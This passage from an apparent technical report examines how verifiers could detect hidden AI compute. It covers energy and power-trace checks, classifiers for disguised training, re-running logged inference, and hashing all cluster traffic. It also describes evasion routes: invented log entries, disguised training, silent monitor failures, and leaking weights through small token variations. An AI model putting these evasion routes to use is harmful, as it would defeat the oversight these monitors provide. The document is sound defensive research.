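For an ordinary audit, it may be more practical to skip operations and convert the log straight into energy:

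*expected energy = logged tokens × joules per token + energy used by idle machines*

The energy per token varies almost as much as the time per token. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent set of measurements in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, covering 46 generative models in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. For language models, they measured the GPUs' energy use once the batch was full and divided it by the number of tokens generated. Larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

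Energy use per token varies with the task, even when the model and the chip stay the same. On one B200, Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per token for conversation and 0.312 for problem-solving, each at its largest batch size. Problem-solving produces much longer answers, so fewer of them fit in a batch. When both tasks used batches of 128, the figures were closer, at 0.209 and 0.312.

Suppose a log lists a billion output tokens from this model but doesn't record the task or the batch size. The expected energy could be anywhere from 42 to 87 kilowatt-hours. If the logged tokens used only 42, the 45 kilowatt-hours between that and the upper figure would be enough to generate more than a billion unlogged tokens.

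Qwen 3 32B performs roughly 64 billion operations per token, ignoring attention, so its measured energy range comes to about 2.4 to 4.9 pJ per operation. This is close to the energy per operation of the transformer blocks on the A100 and well above 0.51 pJ. It only partly supports the assumption behind β = 0.071, because these figures include baseline power that a hidden operation wouldn't add.

Other studies show how much the rest of the setting matters:

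| What changes | Effect on energy per token |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters | 7.3 times as much |
| Basic serving software to optimised software | 25–40% less |
| H100 to H200, Llama-3.2-3B, one request at a time | 6.7 to 4.1 joules |
| H100 to B200, at the same response speed | Median 35% less, ranging from 82% less to 53% more |
| 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, batches of 8–16 | 13–56% more |
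| 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, batches of 65–256 | 0–29% less |

The effects of model size and serving software are from *TokenPowerBench* (2025), and the H200 comparison is from *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026). The other rows are from Chung and colleagues. In the H200 comparison, a model with about 3 billion parameters used far more energy per token than Qwen, which had 32 billion, because the smaller model gave short answers and handled one request at a time. An engineer's private copy of a model could be similarly inefficient, which would make it easier to notice.

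*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) points out that energy per token also does not account for how many tokens a model needs for a task. This is a serious drawback when comparing models, but it matters less to an auditor whose log includes the length of each answer.

Per-prompt figures are less useful. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, in May 2025. They matched each model to its jobs and machines, added up readings from the machines' power supplies over at least a day, and divided by the number of prompts. The accelerators used 58% of the energy, the host computers' processors and memory 25%, idle machines 10% and the building's overhead 8%. Counting only the accelerators in Google's most efficient data centres gave 0.10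 watt-hours per prompt.

Matching models to machines is much of the work in an energy balance, and an auditor could reuse it. But dividing measured energy by logged prompts is circular, just as it was with DeepSeek's throughput. Multiplying the energy of the median prompt by the number of prompts wouldn't give the total, because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The median also goes out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that it fell by a factor of 33 in a year.

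An auditor needs to account for idle energy separately. The Boettiger Lab dashboard calculates one carbon figure per token from all the energy a model uses while loaded, and another from only the minutes when it is handling more than five tokens per second. The dashboard leaves out energy that a node uses while no language model is serving on it. This makes sense for estimating a model's footprint, but it would exclude a program that ran outside the serving software, which is what an auditor wants to find.

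An auditor who knows the workload in detail can predict its energy use fairly accurately. *TokenJoule* (2026) describes a model that predicts energy from published hardware constants. Its average error was 3.4% for inference on a single A100, 6.8% for inference spread over several, and 9.5% against another group's published measurements. If the example cluster used 300 kilowatts for logged inference, a 6.8% error would be about 20 kilowatts, which is more than two fully loaded eight-GPU servers could draw.

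### How accurate the chip's own readings are

Many energy studies rely on the sensor built into the GPU. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and compared some of their sensor readings with those of an external meter. Nvidia documented the sensor as accurate to within 5 watts, but they found an error of roughly 5% of the power drawn, in either direction, which is about 35 watts on an H100 running at its maximum of 700 watts.

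Repeating a measurement didn't remove this error. On one GPU, the scatter between repeated measurements fell to about 0.5%, while the average stayed about 5% too low. The size and direction of the error differed between cards, even cards of the same model. The errors might therefore largely cancel over thousands of chips, but Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed.

In tests, the sensors on A100s and H100s sampled only 25 milliseconds in every 100. If a chip's activity repeats in step with the sensor, the reading can be badly wrong. In one test on an A100, the standard deviation of the error reached 30%, and shifting the timing of the work brought it below 5%. The error should be much smaller for irregular work measured over a whole day. All these errors occur without tampering, and an operator could also falsify the readings.

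### From the chip to the building

An external meter avoids that problem, but it usually measures more than the chip. The auditor then has to estimate what everything else used and subtract it.

| Position of the meter | What it measures besides the accelerators | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip | Very little | May require a new server design and thousands of sensors |
| Each server | Processors, memory, fans and power conversion | One meter per server |
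| The building | Other servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses | A few standard meters |

Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, compared a calibrated external meter with the sensors inside the GPUs, processors and memory of a server with four H100s. The internal sensors missed 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 watts when its processors and memory were under heavy load. Subtracting a fixed allowance for this missing power could therefore be wrong by up to 158 watts, or about 40 watts per GPU.

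That 40 watts is about as large as the whole overhead range in the A100 experiment. If it also applied to an A100 server, the lowest bound in the table of checks would rise from 0.059 to about 0.11. The two servers differ, so this only roughly indicates how much precision the verifier would lose by moving the meter outside the server.

Calibration can recover some of the lost accuracy. When Kocher and colleagues replaced the standard assumptions in a popular energy-reporting tool with measurements of their own server, the largest error fell from 10.3% to 8.9%, or to 6.6% if they knew roughly how heavy the load would be. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) estimated the power that H100 servers drew during training. Without measurements, the error was about 37% using the server's rated power and 27% using the chips' rated power, compared with 11% for a model fitted to measurements.

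Even a small percentage of a building's power is a lot. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an eight-GPU H100 server that peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rating. At that level, the example cluster's 125 servers would draw 1,050 kilowatts. A 1% error in that total would be 10.5 kilowatts, enough to conceal a fully loaded server. The engineer's forty accelerators would fill five servers and draw at most 42 kilowatts, or 4% of the cluster's maximum. The increase on the meter would be smaller, because those servers would draw some power even when idle.

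The share of a building's power that goes to accelerators is also uncertain. Chung and colleagues cite a range of 50–70% for data centres. A verifier who knew only that range and that a site was drawing 1,500 kilowatts would estimate that the accelerators were using between 750 and 1,050 kilowatts. The 300-kilowatt difference is about what 36 fully loaded servers use. An operator could supply a better figure for its own site, but Vercellino and colleagues note that large cloud companies rarely disclose facility data. Companies that lease out data-centre space often know little about how much power each rack or server uses.

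Building meters are therefore better for finding large undeclared clusters than for checking an inference log. Server meters are more useful for checking a log, especially for machines the operator says are switched off. The four-GPU server that Kocher and colleagues tested drew more than 783 watts even when idle, so an auditor could tell whether it was on. If a trustworthy meter stays near zero all month, the server did no computing, at any number format or clock speed. In the example cluster, such readings would confirm the 14,400 accelerator-hours listed as powered off and any of the 9,600 faulty hours when the broken servers had no power.

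## Recognising the type of work from its power trace

A meter that takes many readings a second produces a power trace, a record of how power draw changes over time. Suppose one accelerator draws a steady 400 watts for a minute, while another alternates between 550 and 250 watts every second. Both use 24 kilojoules, but they are probably doing different kinds of work.

The shape of a trace is a poor direct measure of the amount of computing, so *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives β from total energy alone. The shape is more useful for recognising training, which repeats a distinctive cycle. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) explains that each training step has a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that calculates how to change the weights, and an update that changes them. The update probably spends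 most of its time moving data in memory, so the chip's power dips briefly. Inference has no backward pass or update, and its power depends on the mix of prefill and decode. Prefill takes about 80–90% of a GPU's rated power and decode takes about 40–60%, according to *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026).

Baker and colleagues use such patterns in Option C, their third version of compute accounting. The verifier counts active accelerator-hours, as in Option A, but accepts only those with the right kind of trace:

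*hours explained = active accelerator-hours whose trace matches verified declared work*

The expected pattern is called a signature, and it can include the data going in and out of the chip as well as the chip's power use. The verifier could record signatures by running the declared work on its own similar hardware, or the operator might be able to calculate them. If 1% of the example cluster's 366,000 active accelerator-hours didn't match their signatures, the residual would be 3,660 hours, or about five accelerators running all month.

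Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to do the declared work in fewer accelerator-hours without changing its signature. The operator could then use the spare hours for hidden work with the same signature, and the totals would still match. They recommend research into whether this is possible.

### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

A verifier can decide whether a trace matches in two main ways. A classifier is trained on labelled examples of both permitted and forbidden work and assigns new traces to one of those categories. A signature check is trained only on recordings of declared work and flags anything that looks different. Scher and Thiergart expected classification from power to be difficult if a state was trying to evade it, but more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code, which would provide correctly labelled examples of the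 work to be monitored.

Gargiulo and Kulp trained a classifier on the current drawn by one Nvidia H200. They clamped a probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It first separates AI from other work, then training from inference. It was 97% accurate on models not in its training data.

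Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used nine standard readings from the GPU's own counters, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. It needs only one reading a second and no extra probe, but an outside verifier would need hardware that stops the operator from falsifying the readings. Accuracy falls on some disguised workloads. For the hardest, it was 43–87% in Rahman and Tajdari's study and 48–88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, although an additional rule raised the latter to at least 98%.

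Even when training isn't disguised, the 98.2% figure is less impressive if hidden training is rare, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that weren't training. If one run in a thousand were hidden training, the classifier would wrongly flag about 31 runs for every hidden training run it caught.

### A signature check trained only on declared work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson tested a signature check on 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200, divided into five-second windows. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time, and the hidden work was training.

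The check uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recorded windows at random. An unusual window ends up alone after a few splits, so it gets a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to one set of declared-work recordings, then set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate set exceeded it. To monitor the chip continuously, the system scored a new overlapping window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

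On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference. Kimpson counted 47 of these as detected because an alarm was already on when the episode began. The episodes lasted from 5.1 seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before a new alarm was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That last figure is weak evidence about inference, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and spent the other 28.5 minutes on decode, with no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but with so little data the upper 95% confidence limit on the alarm rate is 6.3 an hour.

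One alarm in 8.8 hours is also a lot for a large cluster, because 1,000 accelerators would set off about 114 alarms an hour at that rate. But for Option C, the share of time spent in alarm matters more than the number of alarms, and the upper confidence limit on that share was only 0.1% during idle time.

It is less clear how well a signature recorded on one day works on others. In a rough check with much shorter reference recordings, a reference from one day flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days. At that rate, 29,000 of the example cluster's 100,000 accelerator-hours of honestly logged inference would go unexplained, about as many as the engineer's forty accelerators would use in a month. Kimpson therefore recommends recording the reference over several sessions, as the main experiment did. That experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters, and a company that serves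 many large models would need to record far more kinds of declared work.

A classifier trained on the same GPU did nearly as well as the signature check. Kimpson also applied two classifiers built with Gargiulo and Kulp's methods and data to the new recordings. One flagged all the declared prefill as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of the prefill but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A verifier who trained a classifier elsewhere wouldn't know which result to expect.

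### Loud and silent failures

The signature check depends on its reference, which is the recordings used to fit the forest and those used to set the threshold. Kimpson distinguishes two ways a bad reference can make the check fail. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier can tell something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training and raises no such alarms.

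| Reference | Effect on training | Effect on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 hidden episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode only | Most hidden episodes begin with an alarm already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Decode to fit the forest, decode and idle to set the threshold | All 188 hidden episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
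| Training makes up 7% of the recordings used to fit the forest | One kind of ordinary training missed completely | No increase in flagged windows | Silent |

The third row shows a mistake that could easily be made by accident. A forest trained only on decode gives idle windows high anomaly scores. Because those windows are also used to set the threshold, they raise it so far that neither idle time nor training triggers the alarm.

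A verifier can look for this by running a positive control, which is work that the monitor should flag. Kimpson used openly run training as the control. The working monitor flagged every window of it, while the silent monitor in the third row flagged 0.17% of windows.

A monitor can pass such a test and still miss hidden work. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 clean windows that set the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but stopped detecting the hidden run that most resembled declared work. The control therefore has to resemble the hidden work closely, and the verifier has to ensure that the operator runs only declared work while the reference is recorded.

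### Looking for training from outside the building

Putting a probe on every GPU would be expensive and intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, an October 2026 study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, considers using one meter for a whole data centre instead. All of its power traces are simulated.

When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, roughly once a second. The data centre's power rises and falls with them. The rhythm drifts as some machines slow down or warm up, so a search for one fixed frequency can easily miss it. The study instead divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the sequence of frequencies with the highest score:

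*score = (total strength along the sequence − penalties for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames*

Training produces a strong frequency that changes slowly, so it scores high. In the simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of windows that contained the declared work. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

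A false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about 86 false alarms in a month of five-minute windows. The study therefore also combines the windows from a whole day, which cuts the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day. This daily test caught at least 87% of training runs under the most effective disguises the study tried.

Kimpson and colleagues based their simulated training on published measurements of real machines, but they designed the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with measured traces. They acknowledge that large offline batches of inference, or a group of servers doing only prefill, might have a rhythm similar to training. If so, an honest operator could face many more false alarms than in the simulations.

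### Hidden inference among declared inference

All four studies look for training among inference and other work, whereas an auditor checking an inference log wants to find inference that the log omits. Logged and unlogged prompts to the same model make the chips do the same kind of work. If the logged prompts needed only 95,000 of the 100,000 accelerator-hours in the example and hidden prompts used the other 5,000, all 100,000 hours could still have the right signature, and Option C would count them all as explained.

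Kimpson's monitor could also miss the engineer's private copy on a supposedly idle machine. Its reference combines decode, prefill and idle time, so it accepts any of them at any moment. This should be easy to fix by comparing each machine's power trace with what the operator says it was doing. With a decode-only reference, the monitor flagged almost all idle time, which suggests that decode and idle time are easy to tell apart.

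Kimpson came closest to testing for hidden inference by leaving prefill out of the reference. The check then flagged every prefill window. A similar check might catch someone running prefill on machines declared as decode-only, but it wouldn't help with a service that normally runs both.

To find hidden prompts in an ordinary service, the auditor needs to know how much inference took place. Power is a poor guide because it rises much more slowly than the number of requests. *The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements by Chung and colleagues in which an H100 drew 300 watts with one request in progress and 600 watts with 128, an average of 2.4 watts for each extra request. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) found that decode power even fell slightly at the largest batch sizes. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that once a GPU reaches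 its power limit, additional requests make answers slower instead of raising the power. At that limit, unexpectedly slow answers in the log might be a better sign of hidden prompts than the power reading.

A more promising approach may be to predict the whole trace from the log and look for power that the logged requests don't explain. Wilkins and colleagues' method generates realistic traces from the times and lengths of requests. Its error in total energy is within 5% for most dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but about 11% for the two mixture-of-experts models they tested. When requests are infrequent, each arrival and completion visibly changes the power, so an unlogged request could stand out, but on a busy machine it would overlap with many others and be harder to spot.

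Wang and colleagues predicted average GPU power from serving logs with a median error of 2.7%. If the errors are normally distributed, σ is about 4%, or 24 watts on an H100 drawing 600. By the 3.3σ rule, an auditor could reliably detect hidden requests only if they added at least 79 watts. At 2.4 watts each, that is 33 of the 128 requests, and probably more because power levels off as the batch fills. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different experiments, and calibrating on the particular server might reduce the error considerably.

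*PAGE404* (2026) estimated the number of tokens from a physical trace with an average error of 4.6 tokens, using delays in moving data between memories rather than power. But the experiment covered only 20 prompts, sent one at a time to a small model. This is a much simpler setting than a production server, which mixes many requests together. An auditor there would have to separate the unlogged requests from the rest.

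In a direct test, experimenters would run a service whose complete request log only they could see. They would remove a random share of the requests from the log, such as 0%, 1%, 5% or 20%, and give the verifier the shortened log and the trace from an external meter. The verifier would then estimate how much was missing. The trials should cover light and heavy loads, several days, and both dense and mixture-of-experts models. The hidden requests should share batches with logged ones in some trials and run on separate machines in others. Trials with nothing removed would show the false-alarm rate, and the others would show the smallest hidden share that the verifier detects 95% of the time.

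No published study appears to have run this test. Researchers could try a preliminary version on Wang and colleagues' dataset, which includes 405 inference runs with power traces, many of them matched to request records. They could delete some requests from those records and check whether the remaining ones still account for the measured power. The readings come from the GPUs' own sensors, so researchers would still need to confirm a good result with an external meter.

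## Checking that the logged work really ran

The balances so far assume that the log's entries are true. An operator can shrink the residual to zero by adding false ones. Suppose someone ran a covert campaign on forty of the example cluster's accelerators for a month, using 28,800 accelerator-hours, and added enough invented requests to the inference log to account for them. The hours, energy readings and power traces would all fit the log, because the chips did spend that time on inference. An operator can get the same effect by overstating entries, for example by logging a larger model than the one that ran.

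In nuclear accounting, the equivalent is "diversion into D", which inspectors detect by taking their own measurements of what containers hold. A verifier can't measure last month's accelerator-hours, but it can have the work done again. The same model, given the same prompt and settings, should produce almost the same answer, and an operator that never ran the model would have no way of knowing that answer.

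### Re-running a random sample

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a procedure for re-running logged inference. They want to catch an attacker who controls an inference server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers. An auditor could use much the same steps:

1. The operator logs each request's prompt, answer, model version, software version and random seed.
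2. The operator commits to the log by giving the verifier a short cryptographic summary that fixes its contents.
3. The verifier chooses entries at random.
4. A machine that the verifier trusts runs the logged model on those entries.
5. The verifier compares the results with the log, tolerates small numerical differences and investigates larger ones.

The operator must commit before it learns which entries the verifier will check. Otherwise it could fill the log with invented requests and run the model only for the sampled ones.

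A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks one using pseudo-random numbers. The seed is the starting value for those numbers, so anyone who has it can repeat the picks. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker can't choose the seeds. In an audit, the verifier could help generate the seeds and give each request a different one, which would also make copied entries easy to spot.

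Checking an answer takes less time than generating it. The verifier already has the full text, so it can run the prompt and answer through the model in one prefill pass, which gives the model's prediction at every position. Rinberg and colleagues put prefill throughput at three to ten times that of decode. Using the recorded text also prevents one differing token from changing the rest of the answer. Measuring power during the re-run can also tighten the hidden-compute bound β.

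### The chance of catching a false entry

Suppose a share f of the log's entries is false. A randomly chosen entry is then genuine with probability 1 − f. If the log is much larger than the sample, the choices are almost independent, so all n sampled entries are genuine with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one false entry is therefore

*P(at least one false entry) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

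With f = 1% and n = 300, 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049, so the verifier has a 95% chance of picking a false entry. The sample has to grow roughly in proportion as f shrinks:

| Share of entries that are false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the log, so a sample of 299 entries is as informative for a log of a billion requests as for one of 100,000.

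However, f is the fraction of entries that are false, and a few false entries with very long answers could account for many of the hours in a compute balance. The verifier can allow for this by choosing entries with probability proportional to the computing they claim, which makes f the false share of the claimed hours. If 28,800 of the example cluster's 100,000 hours of logged inference were false, nine entries chosen this way would have a 95% chance of including a false one.

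This calculation assumes that the verifier recognises every false entry it samples. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the same formula with the same condition. If the verifier recognises only half of the false entries it samples, f is effectively 0.5% instead of 1%, and the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

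The formula also gives the chance of a false alarm. If 1% of genuine entries look false when the verifier re-runs them, 300 checks of an honest log have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A larger sample raises that chance, so the method depends heavily on how well the comparison distinguishes false entries from harmless numerical differences.

### Telling false entries from rounding errors

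Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. On a GPU, the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests share the batch. The change is usually too small to matter, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times. The model gave 80 different answers, although the software always took the most likely token.

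Token-DiFR compares each logged token with the token the verifier would have picked using the same seed. In honest re-runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where they don't match, the method measures how far the logged token scored below the verifier's choice, then averages these gaps over many tokens. A small average gap suggests rounding differences, while a large one suggests that something else produced the text.

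Karvonen and colleagues tested the method at a false-positive rate of 1%. It usually needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect the wrong seed or a model with weights compressed to 4 bits. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one mixture-of-experts model running on several types of GPU, the method couldn't reliably detect the smallest change they tried, a slight increase in the randomness of token selection.

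The wrong-seed test is the closest to an audit, because the text came from the right model but not from the logged run. Text taken from another source should be at least as easy to recognise, so the verifier can expect to identify most invented entries with several hundred tokens of output, but perhaps not those with ten. The compression test is relevant to overstated entries, since an operator could log the full model but run a compressed version to save machine time.

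Another approach compares the model's internal calculations instead of its tokens. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a fingerprint of these calculations that takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens. In its tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or number format, with no false positives. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports using it in a real training run, where untrusted computers generated text for reinforcement learning. Checking a fingerprint was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, and the checks could cover a random sample.

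Karvonen and colleagues say TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as compressed weights. But when they fitted the threshold to each model in their tests, the same fingerprints detected 4-bit compression within a few tokens, so the fingerprint itself seems sound.

Their other objection is more serious for compute accounting. A matching fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Processing existing text takes only a prefill pass, but the balance counts the entry as if it had taken the much longer time needed for decode. Token-DiFR is better suited to an audit because the correct output depends on the seed.

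Rinberg and colleagues' classifier also uses the seed, and judges each token separately. It limits a thief to less than 0.5% of the information the answers could otherwise carry. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, but its main text gives 0.01%. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.01% per token would flag about 5% of honest 500-token answers, and 1% would flag more than 99%.

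In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) show how often honest answers contain a mismatch. Across four models, only 0.40–1.75% of tokens differed on re-run, but 41–87% of answers had at least one different token, so rejecting every answer with a mismatch would be useless. They also tested a classifier from Rinberg and colleagues, who had left open how to combine its labels for individual tokens. Raising an alarm at the first token labelled dangerous gave a false alarm in at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 answers.

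The October 2026 paper proposes a sequential test that combines evidence over many answers. The researchers first measure how often honest answers contain mismatches of various sizes. The test then keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after an answer with a suspicious mismatch and falls after one without. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If later traffic resembles the honest traffic used for calibration, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long monitoring lasts. Repeated nuclear balances need a higher threshold to keep false alarms from accumulating, but this test's threshold already accounts for repeated checks.

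In simulated attacks by someone who didn't know the seeds, the test detected every attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. When the attacker knew the seeds and changed very little, the test missed some attacks even after 250 answers.

The attackers in Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' experiments ran the right model and altered a few of its tokens, whereas the model behind an invented log entry may never have run. These detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how easily a verifier would recognise an invented entry. The rates of honest mismatch still apply to an audit, as does the need to calibrate on the particular model, hardware and software.

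### Matching every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to remove the tolerance. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results, even on different individual GPUs, when the GPU type, weights, software, batch size and division of the model among chips were the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they became ready.

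If the operator records these conditions, a genuine entry should match exactly, so the comparison is pass or fail. The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the rounding of four Nvidia GPU types when they ran the building blocks of a model with 4 billion parameters. Re-running 3,200 requests a day to a much larger model might take about 30 server processors, and would give a 96% chance of catching a log in which 0.1% of entries were false. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which most frontier developers use.

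Exact re-runs might also expose unlogged requests that share a batch with logged ones, which are very hard to detect from a power trace. In Cankaya's experiments, adding a request to a batch usually changed the rounding in the other requests' results. If the log lists 31 requests in a batch but the results match only a batch of 32, one request is missing from the log.

This test wouldn't always work. During prefill, batch size made no difference once the text was longer than about 4,000 tokens, and in decode, neighbouring sizes such as four and five sometimes gave the same result. Some newer software, including DeepSeek-V4's, deliberately makes results independent of the batch. A verifier using this test would have to require software whose results depend on the batch.

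All these methods check inference, but the inference in the customer log accounts for only 100,000 of the example cluster's 366,000 active hours. The verifier could check rollouts, evaluations and synthetic data in the same way if the operator logged their prompts and seeds. Training is harder to repeat exactly because it more often uses operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Reproducible versions of these operations exist, but until operators use them throughout, someone could record hours of hidden model use as training.

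### What a commitment adds

The cryptographic summary in the re-execution procedure uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the code or find other data that produces the same code.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each log entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. The verifier only needs to keep the root, which is typically 32 bytes. To prove that an entry was in a log of a billion requests, the operator supplies the entry and about 30 other hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. The verifier combines them and checks that the result equals the root.

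If the operator later changes or deletes an entry, the root no longer matches. But like any tamper-evident log, the tree can't reveal an entry that was never logged. Re-running entries has the same limitation, since the verifier can only sample what is in the log.

Rinberg and colleagues' scheme assumes that all messages between users and the inference server are "correctly logged and securely stored", and they acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by sending out unlogged answers. An auditor looking for unlogged inference can't assume the log is complete. Re-execution still helps the auditor indirectly, because an operator that can't pad the log has to leave the hidden hours in the residual or attribute them to some other kind of work.

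### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A more direct test of completeness is to record all the network traffic that crosses the boundary around the machines, then check that the log accounts for all of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, presents a design for a device to do the recording. It would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world, hash the contents of the traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would keep the traffic itself.

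The verifier could later pick any hash and ask for the data behind it. If the data was part of a model's answer, the operator would have to supply the prompt and the rest of the answer, and a separate facility would run the request again. The operator would also keep a list of which requests each hash covers. The verifier could check that the list accounts for every hash and re-run a random sample of the requests to see whether the list is accurate.

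An engineer who logs in to the machines directly still sends prompts and receives answers over the network, so this record would contain hashes with no matching log entry. In the MIRI overview, Cankaya proposes placing similar devices around groups of a few hundred accelerators. These would capture login sessions and file transfers as well as ordinary requests.

Traffic is easier to reconcile than power because a device can count every byte. The number of unexplained bytes should be exactly zero, like the number of unaccounted-for fuel assemblies at a reactor, and a single unlogged answer would make it nonzero.

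Storing so much data is feasible. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that sends out 200 million tokens per second. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, a year of traffic would fill 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

### What the verifier would learn

The operator needs to know that the device isn't leaking secrets. Cankaya and colleagues propose splitting the optical fibre that carries the hashes, so that the operator receives the same data as the verifier and can compare it with hashes it calculates itself. A verifier might still try to guess short passages by hashing likely phrases until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could recover meaningful passages of fewer than seven tokens within a month, and they recommend hashing more text at a time.

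Re-running a request exposes the prompt, the answer and the model's weights to whatever machine does the work. In Cankaya's overview, the re-run takes place inside the operator's building, on at least three small isolated clusters: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. The hardware that repeats the calculation doesn't receive the logged answer, so it can't copy it. The clusters must agree before a verdict leaves the building, and the verdict normally contains only the fact that the sampled hashes passed.

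Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace these clusters. They let an operator prove, without revealing the data, that it carried out a calculation. Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so 300 checks would take about 67 GPU-hours. But such systems don't yet reproduce the rounding of the original run.

### What traffic records would miss

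Traffic records can show that results left the cluster, but not that hidden work took place inside it. If a covert run stores its output on machines in the cluster, no unexplained traffic leaves until someone retrieves that output. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding devices between the machines and accounting for how much computing the machines do.

They also argue that, after enough successful re-runs, the verifier could be confident that the cluster had no time left for hidden work. This holds only if the verifier knows how long the declared work took. Re-running a request confirms its answer but doesn't make the conversion from tokens to accelerator-hours any less uncertain.

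Someone could also hide results inside legitimate traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, using Rinberg and colleagues' findings, that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second through small variations in its answers. Exact re-runs could prevent most of this leak, but about a kilobit per day would remain because an operator could disguise signals as hardware failures.

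The researchers consider such slow leaks tolerable because most meaningful work produces far more output. This argument is good for stolen weights but weaker for a covert campaign that produces advice. A plan of 6,000 characters is about 48,000 bits and would take less than seven weeks to send at a kilobit per day.

The design also works only if data cannot leave the building any other way, including by radio or through the power lines, so it needs guards and physical inspections. It is unclear whether an operator could explain all its outgoing traffic, since much of it is unrelated to inference.

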